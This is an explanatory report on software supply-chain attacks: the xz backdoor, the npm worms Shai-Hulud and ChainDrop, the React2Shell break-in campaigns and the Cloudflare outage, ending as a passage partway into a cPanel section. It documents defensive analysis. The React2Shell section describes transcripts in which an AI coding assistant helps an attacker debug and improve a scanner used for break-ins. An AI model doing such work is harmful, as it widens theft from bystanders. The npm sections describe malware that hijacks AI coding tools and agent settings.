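In March 2024, Andres Freund, a programmer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins on his test systems were using more processing power than they should. A login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that he first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then found that the problem was in the original.

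Freund reported the backdoor to Debian and a private list of Linux distributors on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the release that day. The public warning followed on 29 March, five weeks after the first malicious version. By comparison, SolarWinds customers had the backdoored software for up to nine months before the backdoor was disclosed.

Linux distributions generally test new software on volunteers before adding it to the stable releases that most servers run. The malicious xz had reached this trial stage. Debian had accepted it into its "unstable" branch within two days and into "testing", the branch that eventually becomes the next stable release, on 5 March. It was also in the beta of Fedora 40, which was due for final release in April. Jia Tan had been emailing a Fedora developer to get it included, and asked Ubuntu to take it on the day Freund reported it. More strangers, using otherwise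 unknown email addresses, had pressed Debian for the update.

The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund had averted a large-scale security catastrophe. That is probably true for Fedora 40, and for Ubuntu if it had agreed to the request. It is less certain for Debian, whose next stable release was more than a year away. On 5 March, for unrelated reasons, other programmers accepted a change that would have removed the link between xz and the login program. Cox cites speculation that Jia Tan saw it coming and rushed. The backdoor might therefore have worked only briefly in new releases, although a few months of access to servers around the world would have been enough to do serious harm.

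The figure of 30,000 packages is a poor measure of this danger because it counts software that used xz for any purpose, while the backdoor worked only on certain systems and only through the login program. If the backdoor had reached stable releases, the result would probably have looked more like SolarWinds than NotPetya, because it waited for hidden commands from the attacker and did not spread by itself. The attacker would never have used the backdoor on most affected servers, but their owners would still have had to investigate and rebuild them.

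Volunteers did most of the work. Debian stopped its build machines and reinstalled them in case the malicious code had infected them. GitHub, which hosted the xz project, suspended both Collin's and Jia Tan's accounts, then restored Collin's four days after the public warning. Collin, whose username is Larhzu, then reviewed the project's code, as he describes in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), and published clean versions two months after the discovery.

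In August 2025, researchers at the security company Binarly found the xz Utils backdoor in several old Debian images on Docker Hub, a library of ready-made systems, according to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*. Debian declined to remove the images, saying they were historical development builds that nobody should use on a real system.

### Exhaustion as a security weakness

The attacker singled Collin out and he controlled the component, so he does not fit the definition of a bystander. But the attack depended more on his situation than on any mistake in his code. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes the operation as years of manipulation aimed at the lone unpaid engineer in charge. A maintainer with colleagues could have ignored Kumar and Ens, or asked someone else to review Jia Tan's releases. Collin had said publicly that he was unwell and short of time, and the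 attacker offered to help.

It is hard to say what the xz maintainer should have done differently. A tired maintainer ought to hand over some of the work, and almost every new maintainer starts as a stranger who sends in useful patches. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that Jia Tan's involvement in so many parts of the project looks unusual in hindsight, but that it remains very difficult to tell such a person from an enthusiastic, honest contributor. A rule that kept out every eager newcomer would leave more projects with a single exhausted maintainer, which might make the problem worse.

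*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several people to review a component before it is certified as safe. This would have made Jia Tan's task harder, since much of the malicious code was in places that reviewers seldom look. But xz did not have several people to review it, and by Zimmermann and colleagues' count neither did most npm packages, so the proposal works only if someone supplies the reviewers.

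There is no public evidence that Jia Tan used AI, and the campaign against Collin began before ChatGPT existed. It took more than two years of skilled work on one library. *Wolves in the Repository* warns that automation could make such attacks easier. AI can now cheaply write competent patches and friendly or impatient emails, so one group could plausibly cultivate dozens of maintainers at once. Honest contributors use the same tools, so a sudden stream of good patches from a stranger is even less of a warning sign than it was in 2022.

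### Undetected cases

Cox describes the xz attack as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software, but others may have gone undetected. One discovery is about what we would expect from two attempts if programmers catch half of all such backdoors, or from twenty attempts if they catch one in twenty. The xz case gives almost no help in choosing between these rates, because Freund investigated only because he noticed delays and errors that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

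Some people see the outcome as a success for open source, with some justification. Freund could trace the problem into the code without asking anyone's permission. But there had been an earlier chance to catch the backdoor. Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, had begun to see memory errors on 4 March. Jia Tan, an insider on the project, answered with a supposed fix that Cox considers misleading but effective, and then released a second malicious version that removed the errors.

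Other projects began checking their own mailing lists. On 15 April 2024, OpenJS and OpenSSF, two foundations that support open-source software, issued an alert about what they considered another credible, though failed, attempt to take over a project. Openwall (2024) forwarded the alert to its security mailing list. This attempt makes it less likely that xz was the only project targeted this way, but it doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

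## The npm worms of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, worms on the npm registry automatically stole maintainers' publishing credentials and used each one to infect more packages. A stolen credential lets an attacker publish new versions of a maintainer's packages immediately, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining that ability for xz Utils.

A package registry is a public store from which programmers' tools download packages. The largest is npm, which GitHub owns. According to GitHub, people publish over 30,000 packages there each day. To release a new version, a maintainer either signs in or gives a token to a build system, a server that assembles and publishes software automatically. The registry checks that the token is valid but cannot verify that the right person is using it. One token can cover all of a maintainer's packages. Anyone who installs a package, or anything that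 depends on it, may receive the new version without choosing it. A large part of the registry depends on the most popular packages.

Until July 2026, npm also ran install scripts by default. These are small programs that come with a package and run on the computer installing it, before anyone uses the package. Some packages need them to finish setting up. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains how malware uses these scripts to search the machine for tokens during installation, then uses the tokens to keep spreading. Such a worm needs victims who publish packages themselves, and npm has many of them.

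### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

In August 2025 attackers put malware into Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, and the malware used AI coding tools on victims' machines to look for things worth stealing, according to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The security company Wiz assessed in *Shai-Hulud* (2025) that the tokens stolen in that attack led directly to the first successful npm worm a few weeks later. Unit 42 thought the worm might instead have started with fake npm emails asking programmers to update their login settings.

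The worm was called Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in *Dune*. The earliest infected package that researchers found dated from 14 September, according to Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack*. The worm copied victims' credentials into a public code repository under their own GitHub accounts and made their private repositories public.

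CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) said the worm had compromised over 500 packages. CISA probably counted versions, since SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. According to Particle News, the security company GitGuardian counted only 278 leaked secrets, most of which their owners soon revoked.

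### The second wave, November 2025

A new version of the worm appeared on 24 November. The security company Aikido detected it at about 03:16 UTC and eventually found 492 infected packages with a combined 132 million monthly downloads, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025) reported that two days later the count had reached 754 packages and 1,700 versions. The victims included Postman, PostHog and Zapier, which all make software for other businesses.

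Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports that PostHog had deleted its malicious packages by 09:30 UTC and Postman by 11:30. npm's security team removed those of AsyncAPI, an open-source project, at 11:46, eight and a half hours after Aikido's first alert. New infections then fell sharply, because two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, had caused over 60% of infections. Only 23% of infections were on programmers' own machines. Most of the others were on build systems, which install packages automatically throughout the day.

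Unit 42 found that the November worm also tried to erase everything the user could change in their home folder if it failed to steal any credentials or had no way to send them out. NCSC New Zealand gave a similar warning in *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). Unit 42 did not say how many people, if any, lost files this way.

Counts of the stolen secrets differ by a factor of more than 2,000:

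| Counted by | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Entro's *Shai Hulud 2.0* | All "secret findings" | 8,425,892 |
| Wiz | Different values | Up to 400,000 |
| Wiz | Different values, verified | About 10,000 |
| GitGuardian | Different secrets, validated | About 3,700 |

The last figure is based on GitGuardian's statement that 2,463 secrets made up about two-thirds of those it had validated. All three companies sell security products, but their figures differ mainly because they counted differently. The worm included a GitHub token with every upload and reused the same tokens, so Entro counted 1.11 million GitHub token matches, while Wiz found just over 500 GitHub usernames and tokens in the files that held them. More than half of Wiz's verified secrets were of a type that expires quickly. A single working key can be enough to ruin a company, but the lower figures indicate the danger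 much better.

### From a maintainer to a stranger's savings

The worm often published one victim's data under another victim's account, so a company had to search all the published data to find out whether any of its own had been stolen. Any criminal could browse the same data. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* traced it to 1,195 organisations.

One of the victims was Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency. According to Trust Wallet, the worm exposed its developers' GitHub secrets, which gave an attacker the key for publishing its browser extension in the Chrome Web Store. On 24 December the attacker used the key to release a malicious version, which bypassed Trust Wallet's own review and passed the store's. Customers who logged in over the next two days risked losing their money. The attacker emptied 2,520 wallets holding about $8.5 million.

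The harm had spread from the maintainers of some npm packages to Trust Wallet's developers, then to the company and its customers, who had no reason to know what npm was. Trust Wallet promised to reimburse the customers but received over 5,000 claims for the 2,520 affected wallets, so genuine victims had to wait while it tried to identify false claims. The company has "high confidence" that the theft was "likely related" to the worm. Wiz found both Trust Wallet's GitHub token and its Chrome Web Store credentials in the leaked data, which makes the link fairly convincing.

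The SolarWinds hackers had also infected organisations indiscriminately and then picked a few to steal from. But only they could use their backdoors, whereas the November worm published its victims' credentials, so anyone could use them. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that on 28 December over 90% of the leaked npm and GitHub tokens no longer worked, but about half of the cloud credentials still did, including hundreds of long-lived keys.

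The worm also kept infecting machines. For a month after the first day, Wiz saw 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data daily. Over 90% of these late infections came from a malicious version of the AsyncAPI extension for code editors. The extension's registry withdrew that version on 26 November and restored the previous one, but editors update only to a higher version number, so they kept the malicious one. AsyncAPI published a clean version with a higher number on 24 December, and within days new infections had almost stopped. By then Wiz had counted more than 12,000 infected machines, and the worm had affected over a third of the Fortune 100.

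### Axios and ChainDrop, 2026

In March 2026 an attacker tricked a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million weekly downloads, and published a malicious update. Google's threat researchers attributed the attack to a North Korean group they call UNC1069. Larsen explains in *UNC1069 and the Axios Supply Chain Attack* that the attack used a new version of the group's backdoor, and that the servers controlling the backdoor overlapped with the group's earlier ones.

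AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) goes further, attributing the earlier compromises of typo-crypto in March 2025 and of debug and chalk in September 2025 to the same attackers. Amazon had "medium" confidence in this attribution, based on reused code, similar methods and the servers involved. It published the attribution on 29 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group*, though some news coverage dates it to August, when Amazon only clarified that typo-crypto was not one of the cases where the group had tricked a maintainer. Amazon believes that the group wanted money, and that compromising a few popular packages was a far more efficient way to get it than attacking companies one by one. The debug and chalk attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

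The worms continued in 2026. Corgea (2026) lists several from earlier in the year, including Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, but the best documented is ChainDrop, which began on 4 August. The attacker took over the GitHub account of a developer who maintains keyv, a data-storage library with over 150 million weekly downloads, and several related packages. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the company StepSecurity, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. Integrity360 later gave slightly higher figures. The attacker infected the first 11 packages through the developer's account, and the worm then spread to the others, including 141 belonging to the software company ServiceTitan. Hive Pro's *ChainDrop* says that nobody has linked the attack to a named group.

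The first malicious version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC. npm began removing infected packages at 10:39 and had restored the old keyv by about 11:15. The packages involved in the whole attack had 2 billion monthly downloads, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), but the number of infections was far smaller. At its usual rate, keyv would have had about 1.5 million downloads in those 100 minutes, and an unknown share of those would have been older, clean versions.

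Cleaning up was riskier for victims than before. The standard first step after a theft is to cancel the stolen token. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, warned that with ChainDrop, cancelling the token would set off a further attack, so victims had to remove the malware first.

### Three separate claims about AI

Reports on these attacks often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI helped write the malware, that the malware abused AI tools, and that AI coding agents installed the malicious package. A dash in the table means the cited investigators made no such finding.

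| Attack | AI helped write it | It abused AI tools | AI agents installed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | – | Yes | – |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Moderate confidence | – | – |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | – | – | – |
| Axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto | – | – | – |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | – | Yes | – |

The evidence that AI wrote part of Shai-Hulud is thin. Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that it did because one script contained comments and emojis, which language models often add but people also use. If Unit 42 is right, AI may have saved the attacker some time, but the worm did not need AI to spread. Amazon's post on the North Korean group describes at length how generative AI helps attackers in general write convincing packages, but it does not say that the group used AI in any of the four attacks. Udinmwen (2026) nevertheless covered the post under the headline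 *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*. Attackers may well have used AI in all these cases. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks it is safe to assume that all attackers now use it, according to Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. But that assumption does not show what AI contributed to any one worm.

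The evidence that malware has abused AI tools is much better, because researchers could examine the malicious files directly. ChainDrop changed the settings of AI coding tools in infected projects. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, a programmer or an AI agent could then start the malware just by opening a copy of such a project. Google's researchers saw another criminal group hide files in AI assistants' folders and sell the AI credentials it stole. Nobody has published a count of infections through AI tools, and ordinary installation probably caused most of ChainDrop's spread.

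The claim that AI agents install malware is plausible but poorly documented. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a programmer's. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing a package that was vulnerable to hijacking, though not one that had been hijacked. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Sonatype examined nearly 37,000 upgrades that programmers made with AI help and found that 28% were hallucinations, such as versions that did not exist. An invented version number usually just causes an error. An invented package name is more dangerous because, as Amazon warns, an attacker can register it and wait for someone to install it. Investigators could easily miss such cases, since an agent normally works under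 its user's account.

### What the registries changed

npm checks every new version for malware, and GitHub says that it finds hundreds of malicious packages a day. A person confirms each detection, because wrongly blocking even 1% of releases would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers daily. Sonatype's figure for 2025 is larger, at 454,648 new malicious packages across several registries, or about 1,250 a day. But it classed 56% of them as "repository abuse", such as spam and schemes to collect cryptocurrency rewards, and another 28% as potentially unwanted, including empty packages and careless demonstrations. That leaves about 200 a day that might steal data or open a backdoor. Sonatype sells protection against malicious packages, and its headline total is a poor measure of attacks like Shai-Hulud, in which the danger came from a few hundred packages that people already trusted.

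After the September worm, GitHub announced stricter logins, tokens that expire after seven days, and wider use of trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, a build system proves its identity to the registry for each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal. According to heise's *After major npm attack*, the Python, Ruby, Rust and .NET registries already had it, and GitHub had hoped that npm's users would adopt it at their own pace. The November worm struck two weeks before npm's deadline for cancelling its old tokens.

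Trusted publishing did not stop ChainDrop. The attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, so the project's own build system published the malicious versions with valid certificates of origin. These certificates show where a package came from but not whether the maintainer approved it. In the axios attack, a missing certificate had been the main warning sign. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the same weakness appeared again in September 2026. Separately, Bloom found that npm identified trusted projects by name instead of by a permanent number, a flaw that left over 1,500 packages open to hijacking. GitHub fixed it on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

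Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, addresses the problem more directly. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how a build system can prepare a release, which is held until a maintainer approves it from a trusted device. This might have stopped the first ChainDrop releases, but it is optional and gives volunteers another task.

The biggest change came on 8 July, when npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them (The Hacker News, 2026). Install scripts had caused 99% of the November infections. ChainDrop also relied on them, yet it spread widely less than four weeks after the release, presumably because many programmers and build systems were still using older versions of npm. Attackers have also begun to avoid install scripts. In September, a package with millions of downloads hid its malicious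 code in the part that runs during normal use, according to *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that later that month, a worm that also ran only when people used the code hit npm and PyPI at once. Old malware can also get through. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes four npm releases containing a version of the worm that researchers had already documented.

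A simpler defence is to wait before installing new releases. pnpm, an alternative tool for installing npm packages, has imposed a 24-hour delay by default since April 2026, while npm offers a delay that is off by default, according to the technical blogger Robert. A day's wait would have protected people from the malicious keyv, which lasted 100 minutes. Waiting works even if everybody does it, because security companies scan new releases within minutes, before anyone has to install them. It does not protect against malware that stays hidden for more than a day, and it can delay patches. During an emergency like Log4Shell, when attackers start within hours, programmers would have to override the delay for the one release they need.

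## React2Shell, 2025–2026

On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, disclosed a flaw that let attackers run commands on servers without a password. The flaw, nicknamed React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), received the highest severity score, 10.0. Attackers were still using it to break into thousands of servers in November 2026. Investigators have recovered the attackers' records from three campaigns, and one set is the clearest public evidence so far of AI helping with indiscriminate attacks on a shared component.

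React originally ran in the visitor's browser. React Server Components, a later addition, let part of a page run on the website's server, where the code can read a database or call a payment service directly. Next.js, a popular web framework built on React, supports them. This setup requires browsers to send requests to the server, and React (2025) explains that the flaw lay in how React decoded those requests. According to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*, an attacker could often do anything the application could. That usually included reading its passwords and keys.

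The faulty code was in three small packages, which many site owners had only because a framework installed them. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, warned that any framework using the packages might also be vulnerable. An application that supported Server Components could be vulnerable even if its programmers had written no server functions for browsers to call. Sites that ran React only in the browser were not affected, so far fewer sites were vulnerable than used React.

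### The first weeks

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 29 November to Meta, the company that created React. Meta confirmed it the next day and a fix was ready by 1 December. React's developers spent two days privately helping hosting companies and other projects prepare, then published the patch and the warning together. The disclosure was more orderly than Log4Shell's, but ordinary owners heard nothing until then and had very little time to respond. Bitsight's *CVE-2025-55182* reports the first exploitation attempts on 5 December, less than 48 hours after disclosure.

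*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's national computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, describes a series of attacks on one server. On the afternoon of 5 December, someone installed a cryptominer on it. Over the next two days, other attackers added more cryptominers and several backdoors, and over 100 internet addresses sent the server suspicious requests. On the evening of 7 December, somebody defaced the website with a warning in four languages that it had the React2Shell flaw and needed patching immediately. The break-ins came to light only after a user of the site reported the defacement, which was the most visible of the intrusions and probably the least harmful.

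By 12 December, researchers knew of more than 50 compromised organisations, according to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025). CISA brought its patching deadline forward from late December to that day.

Estimates of the number of exposed systems rose quickly. On 8 December ThaiCERT reported more than 77,000 unpatched internet addresses. Shadowserver then improved its scanning and found over 165,000 addresses and 644,000 domains, according to Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability*. That is about four domains per address, which is plausible because shared hosting is common.

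Cyber Security News describes all 165,000 addresses as hosting vulnerable code, whereas ThaiCERT's later notice describes them as at risk and "over half" as still unpatched. If ThaiCERT is right, more than 82,500 addresses were vulnerable, which is much closer to the first estimate. Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026) reports that GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded 8.1 million attack sessions from just over 8,000 addresses in about five weeks. These sessions were attempts, and the count doesn't show how many succeeded.

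### Three campaigns

Cisco Talos investigated an unidentified group it calls UAT-10608. The group had built a private website for browsing its stolen data and left at least one copy open without a password. That copy listed 766 hosts (servers or separate environments running on them), all broken into within 24 hours.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes another attacker's server, which was also open to the internet. It held more than 13,000 files, including stolen data, logs from an attack tool called Bissa scanner, and transcripts of the operator's work with an AI coding assistant. A list of confirmed break-ins had more than 900 entries.

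*React2Keys*, published by the Indian security company CloudSEK on 30 November 2026, covers the largest of the three. CloudSEK got into the attacker's systems and recovered a 1.9-million-line record of the stolen data.

| | UAT-10608 | Bissa scanner | React2Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Cisco Talos | The DFIR Report | CloudSEK |
| Evidence | Attackers' website for viewing stolen data | Over 13,000 files on the attacker's server | Log of stolen data and a toolkit of over 900,000 files |
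| Dates | One 24-hour period | Stolen files from 10 to 21 April 2026 | 9 to 19 November 2026 |
| Count | At least 766 hosts | Over 900 confirmed break-ins | Over 19,000 hosts, 400 organisations and 50,000 credentials |
| Role of AI | None reported | Troubleshooting and improving the attack tools, shown in transcripts | Checking and ranking stolen credentials, according to press reports |

The totals are difficult to compare. If all 19,000 React2Keys hosts belonged to 400 organisations, each would have had an average of nearly 50, which seems high for a group that included small businesses. The 400 are probably the organisations that CloudSEK could identify, and ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) describes the figure as a minimum. The React2Keys host count is also about 25 times that of UAT-10608, but it covers ten days rather than one, so its average of about 1,900 hosts a day is only two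 and a half times as high.

These campaigns became public because investigators obtained the attackers' files, which in at least two cases the attackers had left exposed. More careful attackers may have done as much or more without being discovered.

### Where the evidence for AI is strong

The evidence of AI use is strongest for Bissa scanner. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to read the tool's code, find out why it was missing targets, review its test results and document it well enough to rebuild parts of it. Some transcripts show Claude planning improvements. The operator also ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the same server. The evidence for the Shai-Hulud worm is far weaker, because researchers inferred from comments and emojis that AI had helped write it.

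The transcripts show AI helping a person maintain and run an attack system, but not that the operator would have failed without it. The operation's storage records go back to September 2025, before anyone had reported React2Shell, so the attacker seems to have added the new flaw to an existing project. Claude Code probably makes fixing a broken scanner much faster, and a scanner that misses fewer targets finds more victims, but neither The DFIR Report nor anyone else has published a number for either effect.

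CloudSEK calls React2Keys "AI-powered". In *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations*, Faisal (2026) writes that AI tools tested the stolen credentials, estimated their value and sorted them. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes the same steps in more technical detail, but it presents them as automation and does not attribute them to AI. An ordinary script could do much of this work, such as ranking a cryptocurrency key above a login for a mailing-list service. Faisal also concludes that AI found the targets and broke in, although the article describes those stages only as automatic monitoring and exploitation. The attacker certainly used AI in one sense, by running requests on victims' Claude Code accounts.

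Talos reports no use of AI in UAT-10608, whose scripts ran without an operator once they had found a vulnerable server. A fourth campaign, React2STEAL, took place in November 2026, at the same time as React2Keys. McDaniel (2026), in *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions*, explains that the attack ran without AI on GitHub's own computers, through 44 GitHub accounts, many or all of them hijacked. Researchers at OpenSourceMalware found the names of 1,281 victim hosts and considered that number a minimum.

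An earlier GreyNoise study helps explain how attackers could manage without AI. In December 2025, in the first week and a half after the disclosure, GreyNoise collected more than 50,000 different pieces of attack code aimed at the flaw. It concluded that people had written the vast majority, using standard templates. A few looked AI-written, judging by their style and unusually helpful comments, and at least one of those did not work. Attackers' tools have changed a great deal since then, as other AI-run campaigns show. But mass exploitation was already highly automated, so AI had less to add to the break-in itself than to the work before and after it.

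### Ranking victims after the break-in

None of the three attackers chose victims by who they were. Talos describes UAT-10608's targeting as "indiscriminate", and CloudSEK found no focus on any industry or region in React2Keys. The attackers had little reason to be selective, because researching a target would have taken more effort than trying it. Bissa scanner tried millions of targets and confirmed just over 900 break-ins, a success rate of less than one in a thousand, but each failed automated attempt takes almost no effort.

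A person or a program still has to sort through stolen data. Bissa scanner's storage contained more than 30,000 different names of settings files. Programmers often keep passwords and keys in such files. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 500 hours. The operator instead sorted the break-ins by likely value and took additional data mainly from financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies. The React2Keys attacker estimated what each credential was worth and tested the most valuable first.

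So an attack can be indiscriminate at the start and selective later, as when the SolarWinds hackers infected thousands of networks but entered about a hundred. The owners of low-ranked hosts were not much better off, since the attackers already had copies of their credentials and could return to them or sell them. A low rank mainly protects a victim if the attacker runs out of time. If AI makes examining each victim less work, more of the small ones will be worth robbing, and this could eventually affect bystanders more than any improvement in how attackers break in.

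### Where one stolen key can lead

Talos found credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, on 196 of the 766 hosts, about a quarter. A small online shop, for example, might keep a key to its AWS account on its server only so that its software can fetch product photos.

The first harm may be a bill, because an attacker with a sufficiently powerful key can rent computers in the shop's name. IntelFusions reports that the React2Keys attacker used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims. The shop would then be paying for attacks on strangers, who might trace them back to the shop. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that victims paid for most of the campaign. Stolen AI accounts can also be expensive for their owners, and credentials for these accounts were the largest category stolen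 in the Bissa scanner case.

The key may also give access to the shop's customer records. The DFIR Report found a sample of data from a tax advice firm on the Bissa server, along with direct evidence that the attacker had broken into the firm through React2Shell. The sample included clients' tax records, linked bank accounts, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. These clients had no way of knowing which web framework the firm used.

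Hackers calling themselves FulcrumSec said they broke into LexisNexis, a legal information company, on 24 February 2026 through a React application it had left unpatched for months. LawNext's *LexisNexis confirms data breach* (2026) reports their claim that this one application had permission to read hundreds of database tables and a store of further credentials. They also claimed that the stolen data covered 118 users from federal courts, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to American Banker's *LexisNexis hit by second data breach in two years*.

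LexisNexis confirmed a breach but said the data was mostly from before 2020 and included names, business contact details and support tickets, according to SC Media's *LexisNexis Legal & Professional confirms data breach after React2Shell exploit*. Hackers tend to exaggerate what they took and companies tend to play it down, so the truth may lie between the hackers' account and the company's.

A cloud account often contains credentials for other systems. In one React2Keys case, the attacker used a single credential to take every secret in a victim's store. If the shop's stored secrets include its payment key, an attacker can make fraudulent charges or refunds. Talos also found credentials for package registries on several hosts. An attacker could use one to publish malicious versions of a library, as the npm worms did, and reach people who have never dealt with the shop.

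How far an attacker gets depends on what the first key can access. A key that can read only product photos exposes only those photos. The DFIR Report therefore recommends giving every credential as little access as possible and making it expire quickly. Many owners instead use one broad, permanent key because it is much easier to set up.

### Why a patch does not undo the theft

If the shop installs the patch the next morning, nobody can use React2Shell to break in again, but the attacker still has a copy of the key, which works from any computer until the shop or AWS cancels it. The React2Keys attacker also left a separate way back into some servers, which patching did not remove. The shop therefore has to replace every credential the server could read, check for unauthorised access, and look through its cloud and AI bills.

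Revoking stolen credentials is easy to get wrong. Talos found SSH keys, which let one computer log in to another, on 78% of the hosts. Changing the application's passwords does not cancel those keys, and they may give access to other machines that were never vulnerable to React2Shell. Many of the cloud credentials leaked by the November 2025 npm worm still worked a month later.

Other companies can undo some of the damage. Talos worked with GitHub and AWS to isolate stolen credentials and warn victims, and The DFIR Report notified the major victims itself. The React2STEAL data is harder to contain because the attack published it in public repositories, where other criminals can copy it. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, reports that the React2Keys attacker was stockpiling valuable credentials, so some of the harm may come long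 after the owners have patched their systems. The tax firm's clients also can't change their stolen dates of birth the way the firm can replace a stolen key in minutes.

### The Cloudflare outage

On 5 December 2025 an attempt to protect people from React2Shell took a large number of websites offline. Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change to the firewall that protects its customers' sites, so that the firewall could examine more of each incoming request for signs of the attack. An internal testing tool did not work with the new setting, so Cloudflare's engineers decided to switch the tool off (Cloudflare, 2025).

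They did so through a system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds. Switching off the tool triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and affected sites began returning error messages at 08:47 UTC. Engineers reversed the change and restored service by 09:12. The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

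Cloudflare stressed that no attacker had caused the outage, directly or indirectly. That is true of the error itself, but the company's engineers were changing the firewall that morning because of React2Shell. A site went down if it used an older version of Cloudflare's system with a particular set of firewall rules, so its owner could lose service because of a flaw in React even if the site did not use React. The outage was an accident that site owners had no say in, unlike the precautionary shutdowns during the PHP2Shell alarm.

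A 25-minute outage is minor compared with the loss of a company's credentials, and the firewall may have stopped a great many break-ins. Cloudflare has not published a comparison of the harm the outage caused with the harm the firewall prevented. But Cloudflare could have avoided the outage without leaving anyone exposed, because switching off the testing tool was not urgent. A security-related change had already caused a longer failure on 18 November, and Cloudflare had not finished the safeguards it planned after that. On 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would put limiting the size of its failures ahead of all other work.

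### Unpatched a year later

React2Keys found more than 19,000 vulnerable hosts eleven months after the patch came out. Nobody has surveyed the owners about why their hosts were still vulnerable, but the circumstances suggest several reasons.

Many owners probably did not know they had the faulty packages. A small business may have paid a developer to build its site, then stopped paying once the site worked. ThreatRoundup advises such owners to ask their developer whether the site has the patch and whether anyone has changed the keys, which assumes the developer is still available. After installing the patch, somebody also has to rebuild the application, put it back online and check that it still works.

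A week after the first patch, React (2025) announced two more flaws, which researchers had found while testing that patch, and told everyone to update, including those who had already patched. The new flaws did not let attackers take over a server, and the original fix still worked against React2Shell. But an owner who had put off the first update may have decided to wait until the updates stopped.

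Temporary protection from hosting companies may have made patching seem less urgent, although the React team warned people not to rely on it. Owners also have no reason to hurry if they don't notice a theft, and a website keeps working normally after someone copies its keys. In the Japanese case, a user noticed the defacement but not the cryptominers or backdoors that came before it.

Some of the 19,000 hosts may also have been new. A programmer who starts from an old template, or tells the installation tool to use an exact version, can put a vulnerable copy of React online long after the patch. Programmers still download old versions of Log4j in much the same way. Lack of money doesn't explain every case. LexisNexis, a large company that handles data for courts and law firms, had gone more than two months without installing a free update, according to the hackers.

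## The cPanel flaws of 2026

The owner of a React site can install a patch or pay somebody to do it. Customers of shared hosting, whose websites sit together on one machine, usually can't patch the control panel that manages their server. They depend on the hosting company, which chose the panel, to update it.

cPanel is one of the most widely used control panels. Customers sign in to cPanel itself to set up email addresses, databases and files for their own sites. The hosting company uses a companion program, Web Host Manager (WHM), to manage all the cPanel accounts on the server. In spring 2026, attackers used a flaw in the login system (CVE-2026-41940, severity 9.8) to take over thousands of these servers without a password.

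### One server with 300 customers

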